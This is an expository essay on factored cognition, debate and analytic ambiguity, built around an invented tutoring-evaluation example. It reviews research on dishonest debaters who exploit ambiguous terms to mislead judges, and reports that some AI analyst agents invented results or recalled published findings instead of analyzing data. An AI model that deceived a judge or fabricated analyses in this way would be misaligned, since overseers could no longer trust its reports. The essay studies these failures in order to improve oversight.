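The first worker sees this note and asks, "Did the target pupils gain more in reading than similar pupils who weren't enrolled?" A second worker receives only that question and splits it in two: "How much did the target pupils gain?" and "How much did similar pupils gain?" A third worker answers the first of these using test scores and an enrollment list. This worker has no definition of "target pupils" and takes the phrase to mean everyone enrolled. A fourth worker finds the gain for pupils who resemble those on the full enrollment list.

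| Average gain in reading | Enrolled | Similar pupils, not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Began the year behind (100 in each group) | 3 | 5 |
| All others (200 in each group) | 9 | 5 |
| Everyone (300 in each group) | 7 | 5 |

The third worker reports 7 and the fourth reports 5. The second worker subtracts correctly, and the first worker tells the chief that the target pupils gained two points more than similar pupils, but the pupils the chief had in mind gained two points less.

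A reviewer who sees only one step at a time will probably approve every step, because the phrase "target pupils" passes unchanged from one question to the next, and the averages and the subtraction are correct. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the group the third worker counted with the definition two levels up.

The assistant could copy the definition into every sub-question. That works for one qualification, but the chief may have a dozen, and the assistant can't always predict which ones will matter to the lowest-level sub-questions. If every worker receives all the background, the tasks are no longer small, and a reviewer has to read the background too. Factored cognition therefore depends on how little context workers need, which is partly an empirical question.

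### Trials with people

Ought (2018) started with reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. In most sessions, a participant had 90 seconds to answer one question in a tree or pass sub-questions to others. Problems that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such problems reliably with more practice and time. It called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but warned that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

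In a second set of trials, called Relay, participants took turns at mathematical programming puzzles, each working for 10 minutes and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weak evidence against decomposition, because the average puzzle received only about 70 minutes of work and Ought acknowledged that some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. The rules also didn't require anyone to split a puzzle into parts. Someone who helped run the trials later commented in a discussion titled *solving math problems by relay* that it was unclear whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame.

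Ought then turned from producing answers to checking them. In its experiments, an honest expert and a malicious one each proposed an answer to a question about a text. A judge who could see only a little of the text had to pick the honest expert's answer, with the help of sub-questions that other judges settled in the same way. After several months, Ought (2019) had not yet shown that this worked reliably for reading comprehension, and found that participants did not develop good strategies without guidance.

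The most informative trial used movie reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. For each review, Ought (2020) had an expert read the whole text and write a claim about it that they could judge true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using narrower subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review saw one step of the argument at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations, and others saw the main claim with its subclaims, which they had to assume were true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

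Ought analyzed 2,722 judgments. It compared the full arguments with a version that had quotations but no subclaims, and with the bare claim.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

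The judges could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones without reading the review. But the method rejected more than half of the true claims, and the subclaims added little to what quotations achieved alone. Ought said that its results didn't show whether the two versions differed significantly.

These figures also show the method at its best, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. The choice mattered because judges disagreed widely about the same step, and under two other rules that Ought printed, the accuracy of the full arguments fell to 59% and 55%. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments for them, with instructions to choose claims that suited arguments of this size. Ought concluded that the method can identify some invalid arguments but is brittle even when an argument has only a few steps. It expected larger trees and more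 varied evidence to help.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The critic meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentioned that one was a college graduate. Readers of the whole review could tell that the claim was false, but the evidence was scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation.

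Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Judges saw all the subclaims and accepted the argument, but the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Every subclaim could be true while the main claim was false, which is the kind of gap a counterexample test is meant to expose.

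True claims failed for a related reason. A review may make clear that a film is good by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without ever saying so, so no single sentence strongly supports the claim. The method rejected 12 true claims under one of its rules, and Ought attributed six of those rejections partly to ambiguous or indirect evidence. Similarly, a principal's written account of a program might make the program's purpose clear as a whole, but a worker who receives one sentence can't see it.

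### The argument from ordinary organizations

In 2022, alignment researchers argued about whether better tools would remove these difficulties. Critics of "problem factorization" thought the outcome of such trials was predictable because companies have long had strong incentives to divide intellectual work well. Members of an engineering team have to keep explaining things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, or to discover that the customer wanted something else. Ten people with a shared understanding can design something that none of them could design alone, but the critics argued that the project would collapse if it were split among a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

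One of the critics' examples closely resembles the chief's situation. A business owner knows what a contract is for but not how contract law works, and a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The critics expected an owner who was also a contract lawyer to write a better contract than the two could write together. They drew this from working life and had no measurements to support it. If they are right, it is hard to split a task between one person who knows what is wanted and another who knows how to get it.

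Defenders replied that a tree of AI workers would differ from a bureaucracy. Copies of one model have no careers or departments to protect. Developers can put a lot of effort into one procedure for dividing work and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. If each worker asks two sub-questions, a tree with a hundred levels contains around 2¹⁰⁰ workers, who could use strategies that no human organization could try. Defenders added that companies, though wasteful, achieve things that individuals can't. One defender had predicted before the Relay trials that 10 minutes would be too short for a hard puzzle, because explaining partial work takes so long.

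The critics answered that most people in bureaucracies are already trying to help, and that bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow. They agreed that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But a general method for supervising AI has to divide almost every problem it is applied to, and one part that doesn't divide well can spoil the result.

The critics' analogy is weaker where a company's trouble comes from rivalry or poor training, which copies of a model could avoid. But meaning can drift without either. The worker who misread "target pupils" was honest and competent, and a larger tree would only have added more workers who lacked the definition. The defenders' point about procedures is more promising, since a rule could require every sub-question to define its terms. Copies of one model may also understand a short phrase in the same way, which strangers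 can't rely on doing. But if the copies' shared understanding differs from the chief's, their agreement will make the mistake harder to notice.

### Words that change meaning between steps

Barnes and colleagues met a similar problem while testing debate, in which two experts argue for different answers and a judge without their expertise picks one. To keep the judge's task small, the debaters select one disputed claim from each round, and the next round deals only with that claim. The judge decides the whole debate on the last claim, which is very narrow. The questions were physics puzzles, and each argument was limited to 250 characters.

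The short arguments left key terms ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater can exploit this. The debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. But X has two readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. Whichever step the opponent challenges, the debater adopts the reading that makes that step correct.

In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. The debater counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first group is 2, 3 and 5. The second contains two primes, 5 and 7, only if "between" includes 5, and then the total counts 5 twice. The physics debates had subtler cases, such as whether "the iceberg" included a bubble of air trapped inside it.

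This can happen without any dishonesty when different workers answer the parts. Suppose the city spends $180,000 on tutoring for 300 enrolled pupils, of whom 150 attend regularly. One worker is asked how much more "pupils in the program" gained than similar pupils, counts only the regular attenders, and answers six points. Another is asked what the program costs for each pupil in it, counts everyone enrolled, and answers $600. Both readings are reasonable, but the assistant combines the answers and tells the chief that the city gets six extra points for $600 a pupil. If the other 150 pupils gained nothing extra, the city gets an average of three extra points for $600 per enrolled pupil, or six for $1,200 per regular attender, so the true cost of each point is twice what the chief was told.

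Barnes and colleagues proposed a remedy they call cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient reading. If it gives a consistent definition, the other debater can attack whichever step fails under that definition. If its answers vary, the other debater can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues found this promising in several practical examples. More simply, an AI assistant could ask each worker which pupils it counted before combining the figures.

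Dishonest debaters also often divided a puzzle in a misleading way and then made individually true claims that led to the wrong answer. An opponent who can only challenge one claim at a time has no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe a fix that adds a question to each round about which answer is better, given all the questions and answers in that round. The opponent can then challenge how the claims fit together. They also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, which can itself be ambiguous, and instead asked which of two answers was better.

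Barnes and Christiano later found that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long that neither side could locate its flaw. They thought this might limit both debate and amplification. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) still presented splitting problems within debates as promising, but noted that existing rules ran into this difficulty. A newer set of rules avoids it in theory, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of individual steps.

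All of this work tries to find the correct answer to a question that has one. Barnes and colleagues required each of their physics puzzles to have a single right answer that anyone who understood the puzzle would see. Several candidates turned out to be underspecified, so that someone could reasonably argue for a different answer, and the team hoped to fix these by rewording them. "Is the new tutoring program working?" would have failed the same requirement, and only the chief can say whether a reworded version is fair.

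### Faithful reasoning and the asker's question

Researchers later tried factored cognition with language models in place of people. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three ways for a model to reason before answering. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step. In the second method, it writes sub-questions and answers them within the same text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question. It can use those answers to revise the remaining sub-questions, and it then chooses an answer to the original question based on the full set of sub-questions and answers.

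The goal was for the written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. One test inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on what it wrote. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. If the model adopts the suggestion without mentioning it, the reasons it gave were not its real ones.

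| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, same context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful on both tests, but accuracy was about four points lower than with chain of thought. The model got 79.7% right when given worked examples but no written reasoning, and factored decomposition improved on that by only about a third as much as chain of thought did. Factored decomposition had no clear advantage in a third test, which used examples whose correct answer was always "A". The experiment covered 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a single model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. These figures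 are historical and give little indication of how large the trade-off is for current models.

The model left necessary context out of some sub-questions, so they could not be answered. When it got no answer, it sometimes asked again without adding the context, even though Radhakrishnan and colleagues had revised their worked examples to prevent this. A missing answer at least shows that something went wrong, but the worker who misread "target pupils" returned a plausible number, so nothing prompted the assistant to rephrase the question.

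Faithfulness in this sense means that a model accurately reports its own reasoning, which is separate from whether it answers the question the person asked. Suppose an assistant concludes that tutoring works because attendance and scores rose, and reports that. The report is faithful to its reasoning but answers a different question from the chief's. An assistant could also give the chief the comparison they wanted while hiding how it found the figures.

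Separate contexts can make a worker's answer less biased but also less faithful to the original question. A worker who never sees the chief's remark, "I think it's working, but I'd like your view," can't be swayed by it. But the same separation hides the chief's other remark, that the program is meant for struggling readers. An assistant would have to remove the first remark and pass on the second, which it can do only if it can already distinguish the parts of the request that express a hope from those that define the question.

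Good sub-questions also don't guarantee good answers. Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, gave models sub-questions written by people. Answering them one by one helped when the models had little or no training on the task. Once they had trained on a few hundred examples or more, answering the whole question directly worked as well or better. In a sample of 50 errors from the step-by-step method, 40% came from a mistake at an earlier step. For example, one model wrongly answered that the band Deerhunter played Christian rock, then correctly combined that with a true answer about another band to reach a false conclusion. This is an error rather than drift, but some drift has the same cause, which is that the last step uses earlier answers without checking them.

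More recent work makes narrower claims for decomposition. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that splitting a question doesn't supply facts a model lacks, but does help the model say that it doesn't know. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes a system that splits a long answer into sentences for checking and has the model restore each sentence's subject, so that a search for evidence includes "Mount Rainier" instead of a pronoun. The same method could replace "target pupils" with its definition if the definition appears somewhere in the text. If the chief mentioned struggling readers only in a meeting, the assistant has to ask what the term means.

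## One question, many analysts

The workers in a decomposition usually see different sub-questions, so nobody notices when two of them have understood the original question differently. Such differences show up when several analysts answer the same question and someone compares their answers. Social scientists have run many studies of this kind, mainly to learn how far published results depend on who does the analysis. The studies also help to separate disagreement about what the question means from disagreement about how to answer it once its meaning is settled.

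### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

In *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams of analysts whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams had the same data on about 2,000 players in four European countries and the referees they had played under in their careers. Two raters had scored each player's skin tone from photographs.

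Each team reported an odds ratio, which here is the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Because red cards are rare, a ratio of 1.31 roughly means just over five red cards in 1,000 games for players with very dark skin, compared with four for players with very light skin. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant link. Depending on the team, someone who had hired only one might have heard that dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card, or nearly three times the odds.

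Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread, and concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid even among honest experts. Two sociologists who reanalyzed the data in 2021 put most of the blame on the question. They found at least four readings of it in the teams' reports:

- Do dark-skinned players get more red cards on average, for whatever reason?
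- Do referees treat players differently because of their skin tone, when everything else relevant is equal?
- Which factors best account for red cards, and is skin tone one of them?
- What new or surprising results can an unusual method produce? (Some teams chose unorthodox methods because so many others were already running standard ones.)

The teams' emails show the same disagreement. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) quotes one team that wanted to include most of the other variables in the data but added that "ultimately we can't be sure given the way the question was framed." Another team assumed the question was about players who get more red cards solely because of their skin tone. A third left out players' positions, against its reviewers' advice, reasoning that a descriptive statement doesn't depend on why a player gets more cards.

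### Why the readings need different models

Each reading has its own estimand, the exact quantity that an analyst sets out to estimate. For the descriptive reading, the estimand is the difference in red-card risk between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. For the discrimination reading, it is the part of that difference that remains between players who are alike in other relevant ways. If Y is whether a player gets a red card, X is skin tone and C stands for the other characteristics, the two models are:

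Y = a + bX + error

Y = a* + b*X + cC + error

The descriptive answer is b and the discrimination answer is b*. They usually differ if the characteristics in C are related to skin tone and also affect red cards.

In an invented example, defenders get six red cards per 1,000 games and other players get three, whatever their skin tone. Two-thirds of dark-skinned players are defenders, but only one-third of light-skinned players are. Dark-skinned players then get five red cards per 1,000 games and light-skinned players get four. The answer to the descriptive question is yes, but the answer to the discrimination question is no, because referees treat players in the same position alike. Adjusting for position gives the right answer to the discrimination question and the wrong answer to the descriptive one, and not adjusting does the reverse.

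Adding more variables doesn't always help. A player who is sent off can't score for the rest of the game and usually misses the next one, so red cards reduce goals. Adjusting for goals can therefore distort an estimate of discrimination. But a team that only wants to predict red cards has good reason to include goals if they improve the prediction.

The chief's question has the same two readings. If the more motivated families signed up, enrolled pupils may have gained more than other pupils even if tutoring didn't help.

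### How far one reading narrowed the results

The most direct test would be to sort the 29 teams by their reading of the question and compare the spread of results within each group with the spread between groups. The sociologists decided against this because most teams had never stated which question they were answering. Instead, they simulated a set of analysts by fixing the discrimination reading, listing the control variables and model forms they considered reasonable for it, and running all 486 combinations.

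| | Original teams | 486 models for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Median odds ratio | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.06 |

All 486 estimated odds ratios were above 1, and 68% were statistically significant. Of the analytic choices, adjusting for a player's club mattered most, lowering the odds ratio by about 0.12.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of fixing the question. A computer ran the models that two researchers had listed as reasonable, so its results include none of the coding mistakes or odd data-handling choices that 29 separate teams can make. Two teams with odds ratios of about 2.9 also widen the original spread. A smaller check used real teams. Among the ten that had clearly adopted the discrimination reading, the median odds ratio was 1.33 and the standard deviation was 0.10. That supports the sociologists' argument, but teams that described their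 question clearly may also have been more careful.

The simulation also suggests that the difference between the descriptive and discrimination readings wasn't the main source of the spread. One of the 486 models has no control variables, so it answers the descriptive question, and its estimate fell in the same narrow range as the rest. The two readings happen to have similar answers in these data, so much of the spread must have come from the teams that were predicting or exploring, or from errors and unusual methods.

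Another explanation, from Kummerfeld and Jones, is that some teams lacked expertise. During the project, the teams rated their confidence in one another's work. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.01 among the highest-rated teams and 0.51 among the lowest-rated. But raters may have trusted analyses that looked like their own, which would produce the same pattern.

Kummerfeld and Jones also describe a project in which teams using very different statistical methods reached similar conclusions. One of its questions was whether taking the allergy drug cetirizine during pregnancy is associated with more birth defects. The question was clear, but the data were also simple and the analysts were internationally known experts, so the project can't show which of these produced the agreement.

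### When teams design their own tests

The soccer teams had to use the data they were given. An assistant that turns a vague question into checkable ones often has more freedom, because it also chooses what to measure. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) gave research teams that freedom in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*. For each of five research questions, up to 13 of the 15 teams wrote online questionnaires without seeing one another's work.

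One question was how people morally judge someone who keeps working without needing the money. Earlier studies used workers such as a lottery winner who peels potatoes in a restaurant kitchen. A team could just as reasonably ask about a rich executive, and people might consider the kitchen worker dedicated but the executive greedy. Another question was whether negotiators who open with an extreme offer are trusted less. To test it, each team had to decide what was being sold and how extreme the offer should be.

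Landy and colleagues randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants, in two separate samples, to the different versions, so differences in results beyond sampling error must come from how the versions were designed. For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the question with the most consistent results, estimates ran from −0.37 to +0.26 in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Differences in the teams' skill at designing materials explained practically none of the variation.

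Landy and colleagues also asked other scientists to predict the results from the materials alone. Their predictions correlated with the actual results, even across different versions of the same question. Outside readers can therefore partly predict how a particular operationalization will skew an answer, so it's worth showing them the assistant's sub-questions before anyone collects data.

### One hundred published claims

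Organizers of earlier projects may have picked questions they expected analysts to disagree on. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and taking one claim from each. At least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data behind each claim, for 504 reanalyses in total.

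Only 34% of the reanalyses with a comparable effect size came within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d. That margin equals one point on a reading test with a standard deviation of 20 points. With a margin four times as wide, 57% matched. Conclusions were more stable, with 74% of reanalyses supporting the original claim, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2% finding the opposite effect. The chief can therefore trust one analyst's "yes" more than the same analyst's "4.2 points".

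Even so, all the analysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies. The share was 47% for experiments and 27% for observational studies, in which researchers don't control who receives the treatment being studied. An evaluation of the tutoring program would be observational unless the city had assigned places at random.

These claims were clearer than most questions people ask. Aczel and colleagues dropped a study if they couldn't link any of its claims to a single statistical result. For the comparison of effect sizes, they also told analysts which data to use when the original paper reported several results. The analysts could read the original paper, which probably drew some of them toward its method. Analysts still often disagreed, so a clear claim doesn't guarantee a single answer. Aczel and colleagues think vague hypotheses contribute to such disagreement, but their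 study couldn't test how much.

### AI analysts with a fixed estimand

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a similar study with AI agents and fixed the estimand, the quantity to estimate, in advance. Each agent received the estimand, a data set and a hypothesis, then cleaned the data, chose a model and decided whether the results supported the hypothesis. The three data sets were the soccer data, a randomized trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys that included questions about television news. The agents ran on four language models from 2025.

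Another AI model audited every run, partly because some agents in early trials had invented results or recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data. It judged 3,303 of the 4,946 runs valid. Results still differed among the valid runs, and on the election data even the direction of the effect differed.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents different personas. They told a skeptical agent that the hypothesis was probably false and an enthusiastic one that it was probably true. They told two others to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and told the last of these to do so by any means. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the last persona than with the skeptical one, depending on the data set. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs by the two personas told to search for support,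 which reduced the gap but didn't close it.

The difference between the skeptical and enthusiastic personas was modest. By analogy, a chief who says they think the program works may not affect the analysis much, but one who asks an assistant to find evidence that it works could change the answer considerably.

Because the estimand was fixed, this spread mostly reflects choices the agents made after someone had sharpened the question. For the soccer data, though, the estimand was an "adjusted" difference in risk, and each agent decided what to adjust for. Kummerfeld and Jones argue that adding or dropping an adjustment variable formally changes the question, so some agents may have answered different questions despite having the same stated estimand. That is less of a concern in the programming trial, where random assignment makes adjustment less important, yet the gap between personas was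 largest there.

More detailed instructions can reduce the remaining spread. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the full method that one team of human analysts had documented for the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

### Using independent analysts as a test

These studies suggest a way to test an assistant's version of a vague question:

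1. Give several analysts the principal's own words and background, without the assistant's sub-questions.
2. Have each analyst write down an estimand before seeing any results.
3. Give each distinct estimand to several analysts, who work separately.
4. Discard invalid analyses, then compare the answers within each estimand and between estimands.

Suppose analysts turn "Is the new tutoring program working?" into three estimands, all of which compare pupils' gains in reading with those of similar pupils who weren't enrolled. Three analysts then estimate each one. (The figures are again invented.)

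| Pupils counted | Extra gain found by each analyst | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All enrolled pupils | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Regular attenders | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| Pupils who began the year behind | −3, −2, −1 | −2 |

Analysts with the same estimand differ by at most two points, while the averages for different estimands differ by as much as eight, so most of the disagreement is about which pupils the question concerns. The chief may be able to resolve it by saying which of the three estimands are admissible sharpenings, or fair ways to make the question exact. More data on the same pupils won't resolve it. If the estimands had similar averages but analysts with the same estimand disagreed widely, asking the chief what "working" means would help little. The assistant would need better data or a more detailed method, or have to report the whole range.

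Averaging all nine estimates gives a gain of 2.3 points, which isn't the answer to any of the three questions.

Running one model repeatedly is an easier version of this test, but it may reveal only one kind of spread. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment in which six language models analyzed records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompt style and settings. Even runs with identical prompts and settings sometimes produced different estimates. The estimates fell into clusters, apparently because the models made different choices about missing values, the order of records and which records to include. The paper recommends repeating such analyses and using models from at least two companies.

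### Why agreement can still mislead

All of Cui and Alexander's runs followed the same five-step plan. The stated research question was how the reappointment rate differs between departments and changes over time. But the plan's regression step related the rate to the number of appointments, which shows whether departments that appoint more people also reappoint a larger share of them. Even if every run that reached this step had given the same estimate, it would not have shown how rates changed over time. For the same reason, if analysts all start from the assistant's sub-questions, their results can't show that those sub-questions have drifted from what the chief meant.

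Shared data can also lead analysts to agree on a wrong answer. All 486 soccer models pointed to a higher risk of red cards for dark-skinned players, but the sociologists who ran them doubted that referees were biased. The data didn't include how many minutes each player played or how often he committed fouls. The sociologists calculated that an unmeasured factor correlated at only 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would make the result statistically insignificant. In the tutoring case, every analyst might find that enrolled pupils gained more, because none has records of which families also pay for private lessons.

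Independence is also hard to achieve. Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots from their training, and human analysts often learn the same standard methods. Two analysts can also agree on a number while answering different questions, as happened with the descriptive and discrimination readings of the soccer question. If the city later changed who could enroll, two readings of "working" that had always given the same answer might start to give different ones.

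Disagreement between independent analysts is therefore more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one choice affects the result. Comparing the written estimands helps to locate that choice.

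## How people replace a hard question with an easier one

Analysts working independently can all answer an easier question than the one they were asked, because some replacements come naturally to almost everyone. Psychologists have studied both failures described at the start. People often answer a proxy question without noticing, and when they work from a list, they underrate whatever it omits.

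### Attribute substitution

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that many errors of judgment share one mechanism, which they called attribute substitution. A person tries to judge one property of something but reports a related one that comes to mind more easily. In an example from Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002), someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may answer based on how easily they can think of couples who broke up quickly.

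People replace a hard question with an easier one when the property they are asked about is hard to judge, a related one is easy to judge, and their slower, more deliberate thinking doesn't correct the switch. The tutoring question makes this likely because nobody can observe what enrolled pupils would have learned without a tutor, while anyone who has met a few grateful parents can easily remember them.

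In 1973, Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the idea with a description of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was tidy-minded, wrote dull prose and had little interest in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated the relative sizes of the fields. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Kahneman and Tversky told this group that the description dated from when Tom was in high school and was based on personality tests of doubtful validity.

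With such poor evidence about Tom, the third group should have relied mainly on the sizes of the fields. The description fitted the smaller fields best, so resemblance and size pointed in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.65. Yet the third group's average rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the resemblance rankings. They had apparently answered "Whom does Tom resemble?" (The correlation compares group averages, so it doesn't show that every participant did this.)

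The participants may have understood "likely" to mean something close to "similar", but Kahneman doubts that educated people think probability means similarity. He also notes that people revise or drop their answer when they notice that they have answered a different question. He does accept this kind of explanation in some cases. When basketball fans estimated the home team's chance of winning each of 20 games, their estimates correlated 0.99 with their ratings of the teams' relative strength, and relative strength is a fair reading of that question.

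Gigerenzer (1991) objected more broadly that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory. The best-known example concerns Linda, whom Kahneman and Tversky described as a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. In one experiment, 89% of participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer pointed out that the error becomes much less common when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. But the Tom W. correlation is evidence of substitution whether or not we call the answers errors.

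More recent data confirm that people often rank combinations of events too high. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, examined 553 Americans' estimates of the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states in 2020. In 58.5% of judgments about two results together, participants rated the combination as likelier than at least one of its parts. Random error in the estimates could also cause this, so the figure is better evidence that people make the mistake than that substitution causes it.

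Another famous demonstration has held up less well. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the correlation between the answers was −0.012, according to a later paper quoted by Econlib, an economics website. When the dating question came first, it was 0.66, as if students had used their dating lives to judge their lives as a whole. But a 2005 meta-analysis, co-written by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack and cited on his blog, Replication Index, found that earlier questions had only a small and inconsistent effect on reported life satisfaction. Opening an assistant's report with parents' satisfaction may affect the chief's overall verdict, but probably by much less than the original study suggests.

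### What a list leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault trees*, 1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other participants saw a tree with only three of the named branches.

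Every version of the tree was logically complete, because any cause missing from the named branches belonged under "all other problems". People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to that branch and a combined 39% to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. When the tree omitted those three, "all other problems" should have received about 46.8% but received 14.0%. When it omitted the other three named branches instead, "all other problems" should have received 61.1% but received 22.7%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the share of failures due to the missing causes.

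Some of this may reflect how people interpret the branches. Other psychologists later suggested that when a branch disappears, people move its causes to a neighboring one. A participant who can't find "battery" might count a dead battery under "ignition". That is a reasonable way to use an incomplete list, but it changes what "ignition" covers.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people consider it more important, while adding detail within branches had only small effects. An assistant could therefore change the chief's impression without changing any facts. If it replaces "Did the sessions run as planned?" with separate questions about pupils' and tutors' attendance, delivery may seem more important to the chief.

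### Why unpacking a category changes its probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation of such effects. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support a person finds for description A, and B is the alternative, the judged probability of A is

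P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If someone unpacks A into separate possibilities A₁ and A₂, the theory states that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid, so the total support usually grows.

Suppose "tutoring helped" has a support of 60 in the chief's mind and "tutoring didn't help" has 40. The chief gives failure a probability of 40/100, or 40%. The assistant then describes failure as "pupils skipped sessions, or the tutors were poorly trained, or pupils missed lessons they needed". If each possibility has a support of 20, failure now has 60, and its probability rises to 60/120, or 50%, even though the chief has learned nothing new about the program.

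Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it a probability of 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%. For "unnatural causes", the single estimate was 32%, while separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. The six separate estimates came to 126%, even though the possibilities were mutually exclusive. Their theory predicts that judgments of two complementary possibilities will add up to about 100% on average, and that judgments of three or more will add up to more than 100%.

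Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category can also lower its judged probability if the named examples are unusual, such as when someone unpacks "disease" into a few uncommon diseases and "any other disease". People then seem to judge the category by its weak examples. The assistant's choice of sub-questions therefore matters as well as their number. A long list of far-fetched ways for tutoring to fail might reassure the chief.

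### When the measure becomes the goal

Attribute substitution can happen in a moment, but organizations can replace a goal with a measure for years. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers lose sight of the goal a measure represents and act as though the measure were the goal. NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy* gives the example of employees who focus on raising customer survey scores instead of serving customers well. Unlike people who knowingly game a score, managers who surrogate may sincerely believe they are pursuing the goal.

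Tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but surrogation can happen without it. ERIM's *Surrogation* summarizes a study in which the presence of a measure was enough to cause it. The chief could therefore start to treat "test scores rose" as the meaning of "working" just because the assistant reports scores every term.

In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found less surrogation when managers' pay depended on several measures of the same goal instead of one (*Lost in translation*, 2012). The same researchers reported that managers who had helped select the strategy were also less prone to surrogation (*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, 2013). Harris and Tayler also recommend loosening the link between measures and pay, according to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019).

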